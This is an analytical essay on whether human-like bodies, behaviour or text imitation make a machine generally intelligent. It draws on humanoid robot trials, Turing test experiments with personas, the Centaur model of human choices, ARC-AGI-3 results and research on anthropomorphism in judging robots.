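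A demonstration from November 2026 bears directly on his example. People did three tasks by hand while wearing a mechanical glove that recorded their finger movements and the forces at their fingertips. Nvidia's GR00T 2 model learned from these recordings and then controlled a robot with two five-fingered hands. According to a press release from ROBOTERA (2026), which makes and sells the hands, the robot succeeded in 75% of attempts at striking a match, lighting a lamp and putting the match in water. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at scooping granola and 60% at preparing banana yogurt. The release gives no successful results for tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations. Still, the demonstration suggests that Brooks was too pessimistic if he thought robots were far from being able to strike a match. It also fits his argument, because the developers recorded force as well as motion.

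The Economist reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. Despite appearances, this is probably consistent with Goldberg's view, because a hand may be able to make every movement needed to chop an onion even if the robot cannot choose the right movement at the right moment. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says that robot hands are still far less sensitive than human ones, which can find a single grain of sand.

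Touch is still not a measure of general intelligence. The woman with numb fingertips was as intelligent as before, and she eventually lit the match.

### Tasks the robot has not practised

A generally intelligent robot would have to handle tasks it was not trained to do. Developers seldom test this. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations show robots trained for particular tasks in particular settings, and they advise against assuming that a skill transfers to new objects or places unless someone has demonstrated the transfer.

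*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tests π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on both familiar and new tasks. On tasks from its training, the model took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar in 87% of attempts, but it never fitted a ring onto a peg or placed cups on a holder. On unfamiliar tasks, its success rate averaged 24% over five runs. It succeeded at turning off a light and closing a microwave, among other tasks, but failed at others, such as closing the lid of a laptop. Some of what the model had learned clearly carried over, but it did not generalize as reliably as a person, who can close a laptop if they can close a microwave.

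New objects seem to cause less trouble than new tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on a real robot arm, replacing the usual objects in multi-step tasks with unfamiliar ones, such as a toy chicken and a pepper. VLAct scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for a comparison model without the same preliminary training. Each task had only ten trials. The scoring also gave credit for each completed step, so the figures would probably be lower if only finished tasks counted.

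Figure used a stricter standard in September 2026, when it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its humanoid had never entered. The robot had to tidy away toys, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each, and the four corners of a folded towel had to lie within an inch of one another. An almost finished job counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials. These are the company's own figures and have not had independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The robot had learned all three chores from data that Figure collected elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do them in new homes with new toys and bedding, not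 whether it could learn a new chore.

### The developers' case for a human shape

Developers who expect general-purpose humanoids copy the human body mainly because people have built stairs, tools and kitchens to fit themselves, and because a robot with a human-like body can learn from videos of people. Neither reason is that the body produces intelligence. Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, says the choice is between millions of types of robot for different tasks and one humanoid that can do them all. Figure also reports in *Project Go-Big* that it taught a robot to navigate cluttered homes using only videos that people had recorded from their own point of view, with no robot demonstrations.

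Some developers expect rapid progress. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that AI systems can already plan complicated jobs, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, it will be able to string them together. He told The Economist that a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem would be solved in a few years rather than five, a forecast that Scientific American contrasts with Brooks's. Gajewski's argument depends on robots becoming reliably dexterous soon, which Brooks and Goldberg doubt. If he is right, much of a robot's intelligence will come from planning ability that developed without a body.

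Figure's own experiment shows that the body contributes little by itself. The company trained two versions of its model on the same examples of the three chores, but only one had first learned from a large collection of videos of human behaviour. That version succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for the other. Both versions controlled the same kind of robot, so its human shape cannot explain the difference. The shape may have made the videos easier to learn from, but Figure did not compare it with another shape.

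Results from Physical Intelligence suggest that a robot can also learn from the experience of robots with very different bodies. The company left out one kind of training data at a time and checked how often π0.5 followed instructions involving unfamiliar objects. The full model did so 94% of the time. Without data from other types of robot, the rate fell to 67%, and without data from stationary robots in many other homes, it fell to 33%. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. These results support Sloman's objection, since π0.5 learned much of what it could do in a home from machines with a different shape and from the web. They also support the embodied view's claim that varied experience matters.

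### What the robots' limits count against

Existing humanoid robots that run and do backflips have a human-like shape and, in some respects, human-like movement, but nothing close to general intelligence. They are therefore counterexamples to the claim that such a body and such movement guarantee general intelligence, even if the claim is only about the laws of nature. A later humanoid with general intelligence would not make the claim true, because the earlier ones would still be counterexamples.

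A defender of the embodied view can fairly reply that existing robots lack a person's sense of touch, that most have no lasting memory, and that nobody has brought one up for years among people who talked to it and corrected it. Their failures therefore don't show that a machine with human touch, lasting memory and such an upbringing would also fail. But each trait the defender adds makes the claim less about the body and more about a complete copy of a person. Existing robots provide no evidence against that broader claim, because a complete copy would have the touch and memory they lack.

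The robots cannot show that a body is necessary either, because their clumsiness fits both the embodied view, on which they need richer bodily experience, and Minsky's view that they need better software. A better test is how much a system can do without a body. The Economist reports that Astra, a language model that OpenAI did not design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. This counts against the idea that a machine must grow up in a body.

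## What language models show about human-likeness and ability

Researchers can use existing language models to test whether human-likeness and ability rise and fall together. They can make a model sound more or less like a person without changing what it can do. They can also train a model to predict people's choices more accurately, then check whether it has improved at anything else.

### A Turing test with and without a persona

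*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the version of the test that most scholars regard as Turing's original. An interrogator spends five minutes typing messages on a split screen to a person and a program. Both try to convince her that they are human, and she then has to say which one is the person. If interrogators can't tell them apart, they should pick the program about half the time.

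The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as a human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The programs were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

All the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received useful background, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

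| Program | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but the underlying model was the same in both conditions. It had learned just as much physics and French with the shy-teenager persona as without it, though showing that knowledge would have made the persona less convincing. If general intelligence is a capacity, as the argument against the sufficiency claim assumes, the persona made GPT-4.5 much more human-like without making it more intelligent.

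The bottom two rows show the reverse. GPT-4o can write software and translate between languages, while ELIZA can only match key words and reuse phrases. Interrogators still chose them as the human about equally often. Some picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The persona may therefore have supplied some know-how that the models lacked, which would be a real but narrow gap in their ability.

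The interrogators rarely tested general ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a program that answers every question well can reveal that it is a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures human-likeness rather than intelligence directly. They also argue that superficial tricks alone cannot explain a pass, because the program has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. But they concede that those people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

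Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA.

GPT-5 also scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, with zero for storing long-term memories. Most people could not meet their full standard, but nearly everyone can remember something they read yesterday. By that definition, GPT-5 is an actual counterexample to the claim that passing a 15-minute Turing test guarantees AGI. It is not a counterexample to the same claim about a test of unlimited length, because an interrogator who came back the next day might discover that the model had no memory of her.

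### Comparing test answers with people's answers

An interrogator's impression depends on what she expects people and machines to be like. Giving people and models the same questions and comparing their answers measures human-likeness more directly, but many AI tests compare a model's answers only with a single official answer to each question.

Ying and colleagues found that people's agreement with the tests' official answers was 88% on simple ethical questions and 72% on whether an action was morally permissible, but much lower on whether a remark was supportive. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially labeled unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

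Many participants gave ratings near the middle of the scale and said they were confident in them. A single yes or no loses this information, so Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. Their experiment compared official answers with people's answers and did not test any models, so it cannot show which models are human-like.

### Centaur

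Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to match people's choices, including their mistakes. Their data came from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards and had to decide when to try the less familiar one.

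The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text and used the text to train Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model. They left the original model unchanged and added new adjustable numbers, 0.15% as many as the model already had. Training changed only the new numbers, so that the model would assign higher probability to the choices participants had made. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

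They then tested how well Centaur predicted choices that it had not seen. Their measure is the average, over N choices, of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A model that was certain and always right would score 0. If every choice got a probability of 64%, the score would be about 0.45. Lower scores are better.

| What was new to the model | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
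|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure of the task (a third option) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had one. When it acted as a participant in the experiment with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.

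One possible explanation is that Llama's training data already included descriptions of the experiments from the internet. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tested Llama for signs that it had memorised the texts and found none.

### Whether Centaur became more capable

Centaur got better at predicting people, which is itself a skill. Binz and colleagues report that its performance on tests of other abilities stayed stable compared with the original Llama, and improved on some. It also scored higher on separate measures of human-likeness. So Centaur became much more human-like while its general ability changed little, as one would expect if the two can vary independently.

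The evidence is limited because the researchers adjusted so little of the model that a large change in ability would have been surprising. They were also checking that the extra training hadn't damaged Llama, rather than looking for a benefit.

Centaur reproduced a human weakness in an experiment that involved predicting other players' choices in economic games. Some players were people, and others were artificial agents whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the people but only 35% of the time about the artificial agents, and human participants had shown the same pattern. Binz and colleagues reasonably count this in Centaur's favour, since their goal was to model human behaviour, but someone who needed to predict artificial agents would see it as a defect.

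Centaur's critics doubt that it is human-like in any deep sense. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not a human mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that if matching outputs is the only standard, a system that thinks and one that does not can score the same. It argues that Centaur's developers assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of.

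Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than the original Llama's did. When people read sentences in the scanner, the improvement was tiny and statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all the layers they had examined. These results weakly support the idea that Centaur and people use a similar process, since two systems can carry similar information and use it differently.

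The researchers also used Centaur to find a mechanism. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This explained the choices better than older theories had, but Centaur still predicted them better. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A simple formula that combined the two strategies then predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. The critics are right that prediction is not a theory, since Centaur predicted the choices without explaining them, but its predictions helped the researchers find one.

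This dispute matters to anyone who defines human-likeness by process. If human-likeness means similar behaviour, Centaur became more human-like even if the critics are right about its mechanism, while its other abilities hardly changed.

### What models do without a body

Some of the strongest results for language models come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

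score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 20 actions where that person took 10 gets 25%, so a low score may mean the model solved the level inefficiently. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses (the software that connects the model to the game), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so that Astra could keep using them. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

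It is debatable which score is fairer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings available to every user. By that rule, the higher score is legitimate if the settings are not specific to the test. The lower score still shows how much Astra's performance depends on a record of its own earlier thinking.

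At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported no newer result on the test. It also noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work, so it is unclear whether the model meets OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

Other recent models have uneven abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Yet no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the benchmark's puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness let it keep its reasoning.

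Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. It gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One private test is weak evidence, but the result resembles the trouble humanoid robots have with chores they haven't practised.

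These results bear on whether general intelligence requires a human body. Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently without hands or a childhood, so that ability, at least, does not require a human-like body. A defender of the embodied view could answer that a game gives the model something to act on and observe, which would count as a virtual body on Tan and Jaiswal's definition, but that body would still not be human-like.

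The results cannot show whether human traits are sufficient, because Astra's success without a body says nothing about what a body would guarantee.

### Whether copying human text produced the ability

Language models are also the best real example for a defender of the sufficiency claim. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They don't program arithmetic or French into it, but a model that can divide will better predict what follows "If twelve eggs cost £3, then twenty cost", and a model that knows French will do better on French novels. By learning to copy one human behaviour, writing, these models picked up many abilities that nobody had listed in advance.

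Centaur gives this argument some support. Binz and colleagues built it on Llama because Llama had already learned so much from text. They also trained Minitaur, a version based on a much smaller Llama model, in the same way. Minitaur predicted people's behavior well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones. A machine seems to need a good deal of ability to behave like a person across many situations.

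This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that imitating humans guarantees general intelligence. Both Llama models learned by predicting text, but the larger one became more capable. The ability a model gains from imitation therefore depends on other things, such as model size.

It is also unclear whether language models owe their abilities to their likeness to a person. No one person writes like a tax lawyer, a chemist and a Portuguese poet. A model trained on all their writing imitates something closer to a library than a person, and that library contains solutions to a great many problems. The breadth of the model's abilities may come from what the texts are about rather than from their human authorship. GPT-4.5 had learned from human text in both of Jones and Bergen's conditions, but most interrogators took it for a person only when it was given a persona.

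Developers now also train language models with a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. They give the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as equations to solve or software that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. This training rewards correct answers rather than imitation, so a correct proof earns the same reward whether or not any mathematician would have thought of it.

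Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has added. The Decoder suggests that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles might explain Opus 5's progress on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic has not explained it, and ARC Prize credits better logical reasoning. The best score on the test rose from 0.37% to at least 62.7% in about six months. People can't have written enough new text in that time to account for the rise, so something besides more human writing to copy must have contributed. Possible contributors include training on checkable problems, larger models and better use of memory.

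The later training also builds on the earlier imitation of text. A program that typed random characters would almost never solve an equation, so it would have almost no successful attempts to learn from. Imitating text first gives the model a reasonable chance of success. Both kinds of training probably matter, but we can't tell from the finished models how much each contributed, because they have had both.

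### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the causes by training several models of the same size, with the same amount of computing power, on different material:

1. A broad collection of human text.
2. Checkable problems only, starting with ones so easy that random attempts sometimes succeed.
3. The broad collection of text, followed by checkable problems.
4. Human text that is just as natural but covers very little, such as millions of hours of small talk.

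Researchers would then test every model on tasks that none had been trained on, and measure how human-like each model was by how well it predicted people's choices, as Binz and colleagues did.

If the first model had much broader abilities than the second, that would support imitation as the main cause. If the second came close to the first, that would show that a machine can gain broad ability without copying people's writing. The third model's lead over the first would show what the checkable problems had added, though the third would have to train on less text to stay within the same computing budget.

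The fourth model matters most to the sufficiency claim. If it chatted like a person but could do little else, the broad abilities of existing models would come more from the content of human writing than from how human-like that writing is. If it were unexpectedly good at chemistry or planning, defenders of the sufficiency claim would have much better evidence than they have now.

The second model's result would be harder to interpret because people would have chosen its problems. Human influence would still affect the model, and if it failed, the cause might be a poor choice of problems.

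## Whether human-likeness distorts judgements of machines

The distortion claim is about people's beliefs, so it needs a different kind of evidence from the arguments about copies, bodies and language models. It is true only if people believe that human-like traits guarantee general intelligence, this belief changes how they judge machines, and the change makes their judgements worse. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence. For example, someone might rate a robot with a face as cleverer than one without, but have no opinion about whether human-like traits guarantee general intelligence, and the higher rating might be correct.

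### Who holds the sufficiency claim

Early AI researchers took people as their model. Dietrich and colleagues note that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described their General Problem Solver in 1961 as "a program that simulates human thought". In 1976 Newell and Simon presented AI as a way to understand human intelligence by replicating it. The CYC project of the 1980s tried to replicate human common sense.

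A researcher who wants to replicate human thought assumes at most that a complete copy of it would be intelligent, which is hard to deny. This doesn't commit the researcher to the tempting form of the sufficiency claim. Dietrich and colleagues also describe an attitude closer to the mistake. Many scientists of the 1950s thought that the best thinking was logical, so it might have seemed natural to them that a machine able to prove theorems would be generally intelligent. Newell and Simon had a theorem-proving program by 1956, and it was not generally intelligent. But Dietrich and colleagues only suggest that this attitude was common at the time, and they name nobody who drew the inference.

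Other researchers deny that AGI has to resemble people. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a machine could match human performance without human-like thought processes, and even without "general" intelligence. If he is right, human-likeness is not necessary for AGI, but it could still be sufficient. Pennachin and Goertzel also denied that a machine must converse to be AGI, but they accepted that the ability to converse would be sufficient. This is one of the more defensible sufficiency claims, because unrestricted dialogue requires far more of a machine than a realistic face does.

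The history of the term "AGI" also gives little evidence that experts confuse AGI with human appearance. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in 2002, when Pennachin and Goertzel were looking for a book title, although Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel contrasted AGI with programs that do one thing in one setting. An AGI would adapt when its goals or circumstances changed and carry knowledge from one setting to another, both of which a machine could do without a face or feelings.

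For appearance and tears, the sufficiency claim therefore seems to be a straw man, at least among experts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that AGI sceptics may treat AGI's supporters as more alike than they are. Those supporters do disagree about human-likeness. The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks that building human-like processes into AI satisfies researchers but works less well than general methods that improve with more computing power. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield thinks that studying human intelligence will lead to more useful systems. Anyone who attributes the sufficiency claim to AI researchers should say which researchers and which trait they mean.

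Experts can still make subtler assumptions about how far machines resemble people. Psychologists use *g* to mean a hidden factor that is supposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some AI researchers assume this explanation is right and look for a similar factor in machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that other arrangements of causes could produce the same pattern of scores, even in people. The assumption could mislead anyone who judged GPT-5 by its best scores.

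Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that most AI tests examine one model working alone, much as intelligence tests examine one person. Bostrom's comparison includes the combined problem-solving ability of firms, research communities and all of humanity. A tester who thinks of a machine as an individual may therefore overlook what many copies could do together. This would be a distortion, but it doesn't come from believing that human traits guarantee general intelligence.

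The public may be more likely to hold the crude version. Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, says in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* that people who see a humanoid robot think it is "going to be able to do everything a human can". This is almost exactly the claim that a human-like appearance is sufficient for general intelligence. Brooks has decades of experience with customers and investors, but his remark is an impression and he may have been exaggerating. Researchers could ask people directly whether a robot that looked and moved like a person would have to be generally intelligent, but most have instead asked what people think of a particular robot.

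### Experiments on how people judge robots

Many experiments have found that the more human a robot looks, the more human qualities people attribute to it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) lists mind, cognitive ability, intelligence and trustworthiness among these qualities. In a 2013 study it cites, Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues gave a robot different faces on a display screen. People judged the robot to have more mind and a better personality when its face was more human-like.

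Different features seem to prompt different judgements. Phillips and de Visser report that facial features alone lead people to think that a robot has feelings, understands other minds and can tell right from wrong. Arms, legs and hands have more influence on whether people think it can act on the physical world. Human looks therefore don't create a single impression of a human-like mind, and people who think a robot can tell right from wrong may not think it can do algebra.

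Small changes in a robot's appearance may also make no difference. Martini and colleagues showed people images of robots that ranged from mechanical to human-like. Below a certain threshold, a more human appearance did not make people attribute more mind to the robot.

These studies have two weaknesses as evidence for the distortion claim. Researchers have often compared a few existing robots that differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature changed people's judgements. Some questionnaires also combine the cause (how human a robot looks) with the effect (the human qualities people see in it). The widely used Godspeed questionnaire measures both on its anthropomorphism scale, so a robot with a realistic face could score highly even if nobody thought it had a mind.

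Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020), in *The Eternal Robot*, studied whether people would ever regard a robot as equal to a human. In an online survey of 481 people, mostly students or others from universities, they randomly assigned 246 to imagine a human who gradually became a robot. In each of 20 steps, a robotic part with the same function replaced a human one. The parts included legs and eyes but also memory, emotions and logical thinking. The other 235 imagined a robot whose parts were gradually replaced with human ones.

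After each step, participants rated from 0 to 100% how much of the original humanness or robotness was left, and how much of the original self. The second group replaced the parts in the reverse order, so that both groups rated the same mixtures. For example, a human with two robotic parts had the same make-up as a robot with eighteen human parts. The ratings changed quickly at first, then approached zero without reaching it:

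| Starting point | Original nature left after 4 steps | Original nature left after 20 steps | Original self left after 20 steps | Explained why the change was still incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Robot | 56% | 18% | 18% | 34% |

The last column gives the share of participants who answered a question meant for those who thought the change was still incomplete after all 20 steps. In the group that started with a robot, about a third of the reasons given concerned the robot's unnatural origin. One participant wrote that it had not developed naturally, and another that it was still a machine no matter what happened to its material.

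The study shows that people care about where something came from as well as what it can do. They were not necessarily making a mistake, because history may matter to whether something is human or is still the same individual. Ullrich and colleagues did not ask about intelligence. If general intelligence is a capacity, two machines with identical parts and abilities are equally intelligent whatever their origins. Someone who also judged intelligence by origin would underrate the former robot.

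This would be the opposite of the mistake that the sufficiency claim encourages. Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which people stopped counting chess, Go and face recognition as signs of intelligence once machines could do them. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) quotes a popular definition of AI as a computer doing "what we used to think only a human could do". By that definition, every task that computers master eventually stops counting as AI. A person might be too impressed by a robot's face and also too quick to dismiss a program that solves hard problems without one.

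### What people expect from a robot's shape

In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks offers advice to people who build and sell robots. His first law is that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". His company iRobot made the Roomba, a flat disc that vacuums floors. It can't climb stairs or clean windows, and it doesn't look as if it could. iRobot's Packbot has tracks like a small tank. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, operators drove Packbots up rubble-covered staircases to read gauges in the damaged reactor buildings.

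In these cases appearance was a good guide, because a machine's shape often reflects its job. A human shape can mislead because people associate it with humans, who can do an enormous range of things. Brooks warns that a robot that looks more capable than it is may attract investors but will disappoint its customers.

His warning also suggests that the mistake may not last. A customer who buys a humanoid and finds it cannot load a dishwasher will lower her expectations. Phillips and de Visser similarly describe a cycle in which a robot's looks shape people's first impressions and its behaviour then strengthens or corrects them. If this is right, appearance should mislead people most when they have only seen a video or stage demonstration, as many investors, journalists and politicians have.

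Some optimism about humanoids has nothing to do with their appearance. According to Deccan Herald, Elon Musk has predicted that Tesla's Optimus robot could be five times as productive as a person because it could work around the clock. He may be wrong about what Optimus will be able to do, but his reason would apply equally to a robot on wheels.

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argues that people expect too much of humanoid robots because they look human, and too much of text-generating programs because they use human language. He thinks people confuse these programs' performance with competence. A person who writes a good essay about bridges probably knows something about bridges, so readers assume the same of a program. Language models have become much more capable since Brooks made this comparison in May 2025, so the assumption is now right more often,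 but it is still risky when a model's abilities are as uneven as GPT-5's.

Expert knowledge may not prevent the reaction either, though the evidence here is one person's account. Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, had written many programs that improved an answer step by step, and had never thought of them as learning. Then he ran a small neural network that started with random mistakes and gradually came to add binary numbers correctly. He felt he had created a tiny agent, although he knew the program only turned one string of digits into another. He rebuilt its calculations in a spreadsheet, and still felt some of the same wonder when he showed the program to students two years later.

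But Hawley's feeling did not make him think his program was generally intelligent. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, give the example of someone who says the weather doesn't want her to go shopping. She doesn't really believe the weather wants anything. Similarly, some Roomba owners name their robot, talk to it and feel bad when it gets stuck, but few would ask it for advice. Researchers therefore can't infer what people believe about a machine's abilities just from how they treat it.

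### Sophia and the android fallacy

In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. According to Avila Negri's *Robot as Legal Person* (2021), Sophia's answers impressed several interviewers, but the robot follows a simple algorithm and most of its statements come from a prepared text. This makes Sophia much closer to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that also relied on scripted responses, than to general intelligence.

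The legal scholar Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart use the term "android fallacy" for the mistake of treating robots like people when deciding how the law should deal with them. Avila Negri explains that a human appearance encourages this mistake, and that lawmakers could then base rules on false assumptions about what robots can do. People also attribute consciousness and intelligence to machines that look nothing like humans, especially when they cannot see how a machine's instructions led to its behaviour.

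The choice of comparison can have legal consequences. Avila Negri reports that regulators in the United States treated drones as aircraft, which severely restricted their use. They compared surgical robots with existing keyhole surgery, which sped up approval. If regulators compared a household robot with a butler, they might pay too much attention to the robot's supposed decisions and too little to the company that designed it.

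Sophia's citizenship alone doesn't show that human-likeness distorts judgements of machines. Phillips and de Visser describe such grants as symbolic, and a government could make one for publicity without believing that the robot was intelligent. Citizenship also doesn't measure intelligence, since a newborn baby can be a citizen. The grant would support the distortion claim if there were evidence that officials made it because they thought a robot with Sophia's face and conversation must have a capable mind.

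The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 is a more serious case. It suggested creating a legal status of "electronic person" for the most complex robots, mainly to deal with liability for damage they might cause. To count as intelligent under the resolution, a robot had to exchange data with its surroundings through sensors, learn from experience, adapt, have a physical form and not be biologically alive, but it did not have to look human.

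Supporters of electronic personhood often compare robots with companies, which can own property and be sued although nobody thinks they are people. Avila Negri criticises this comparison too, because it ignores the problems that corporate personhood has caused. He also thinks the proposal confuses unpredictable behaviour with autonomy, when even a machine under direct human control can behave unpredictably. These are good objections, but the comparison with companies does not rely on human-likeness, so lawmakers can make bad rules for robots without committing the android fallacy.

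### Turing's test as a safeguard

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has argued that anthropomorphism creates a problem for anyone who claims to have shown that a machine is intelligent. If researchers readily treat machines as people, others have reason to distrust their judgement. Proudfoot thinks that Turing's test provides a solution, which may seem strange because a machine passes the test by being taken for a person.

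The design of the test helps limit this distortion. Typed messages keep a realistic face or a sad voice from influencing the interrogator. The comparison with a real person also helps, because an interrogator who sees minds everywhere will see one in both contestants and have no reason to pick the machine. Weizenbaum's secretary had no person to compare with ELIZA and was not testing it.

Typed messages hide a machine's appearance from judges in the Turing test, but its style can still influence them, as GPT-4.5's persona did in Jones and Bergen's experiment. A machine can therefore do better on the test by using slang.

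Adding a body would remove much of the protection. In MIT Technology Review's *Robots Aren’t as Smart as You Think* (2017), Angelica Lim describes an android in a kimono that took her order in a café in Osaka. She knew that a person upstairs must be controlling it, but a passer-by might not have. She proposes a Turing test for robots in which gaze, blinking, gestures and tone of voice would all have to seem natural. A robot that could keep this up for 25 minutes would be labelled "Turing 25".

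The label would warn people that a robot could pass for human, but it would be a poor measure of how smart the robot was, which is what Lim wants to know. A robot could fail because it blinked at the wrong moment or pass because it had good manners. A better safeguard is the principle, in the 2010 British principles of robotics that Lim also cites, that users should always be able to "lift the curtain" and see how a robot works, which would let a customer in Osaka discover the robot's operator.

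### When human-likeness helps

Designers of social robots often make them human-like on purpose. Damiano and Dumouchel defend this practice. They see anthropomorphism as a basic way for people to interact with things, not as an error typical of children, which is the traditional view. They suggest it may have evolved because it helped early humans to cooperate. On their account, realistic behaviour matters more than looks. A very human-like robot that moves badly can repel people, while a plain object that coordinates its movements with a person's can seem like company.

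Phillips and de Visser cite a meta-analysis of many studies as evidence that anthropomorphism can improve interactions between people and robots. The benefits vary a great deal with the task and the design. Phillips and de Visser also say it is hard to know whether the benefits come from the human-like features or from the qualities people attribute to the robot.

Human-like design can improve people's interactions with a robot while making their judgements of it worse. A patient might follow a robot's exercise programme more faithfully because she wrongly thinks it cares about her. The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to social robots on similar grounds, because she thinks they offer only the illusion of a relationship. But a patient who overestimates a robot's feelings may still judge accurately what it can do. The meta-analysis is evidence against the view that human-like design is always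 harmful, but not against the claim that it distorts judgement.

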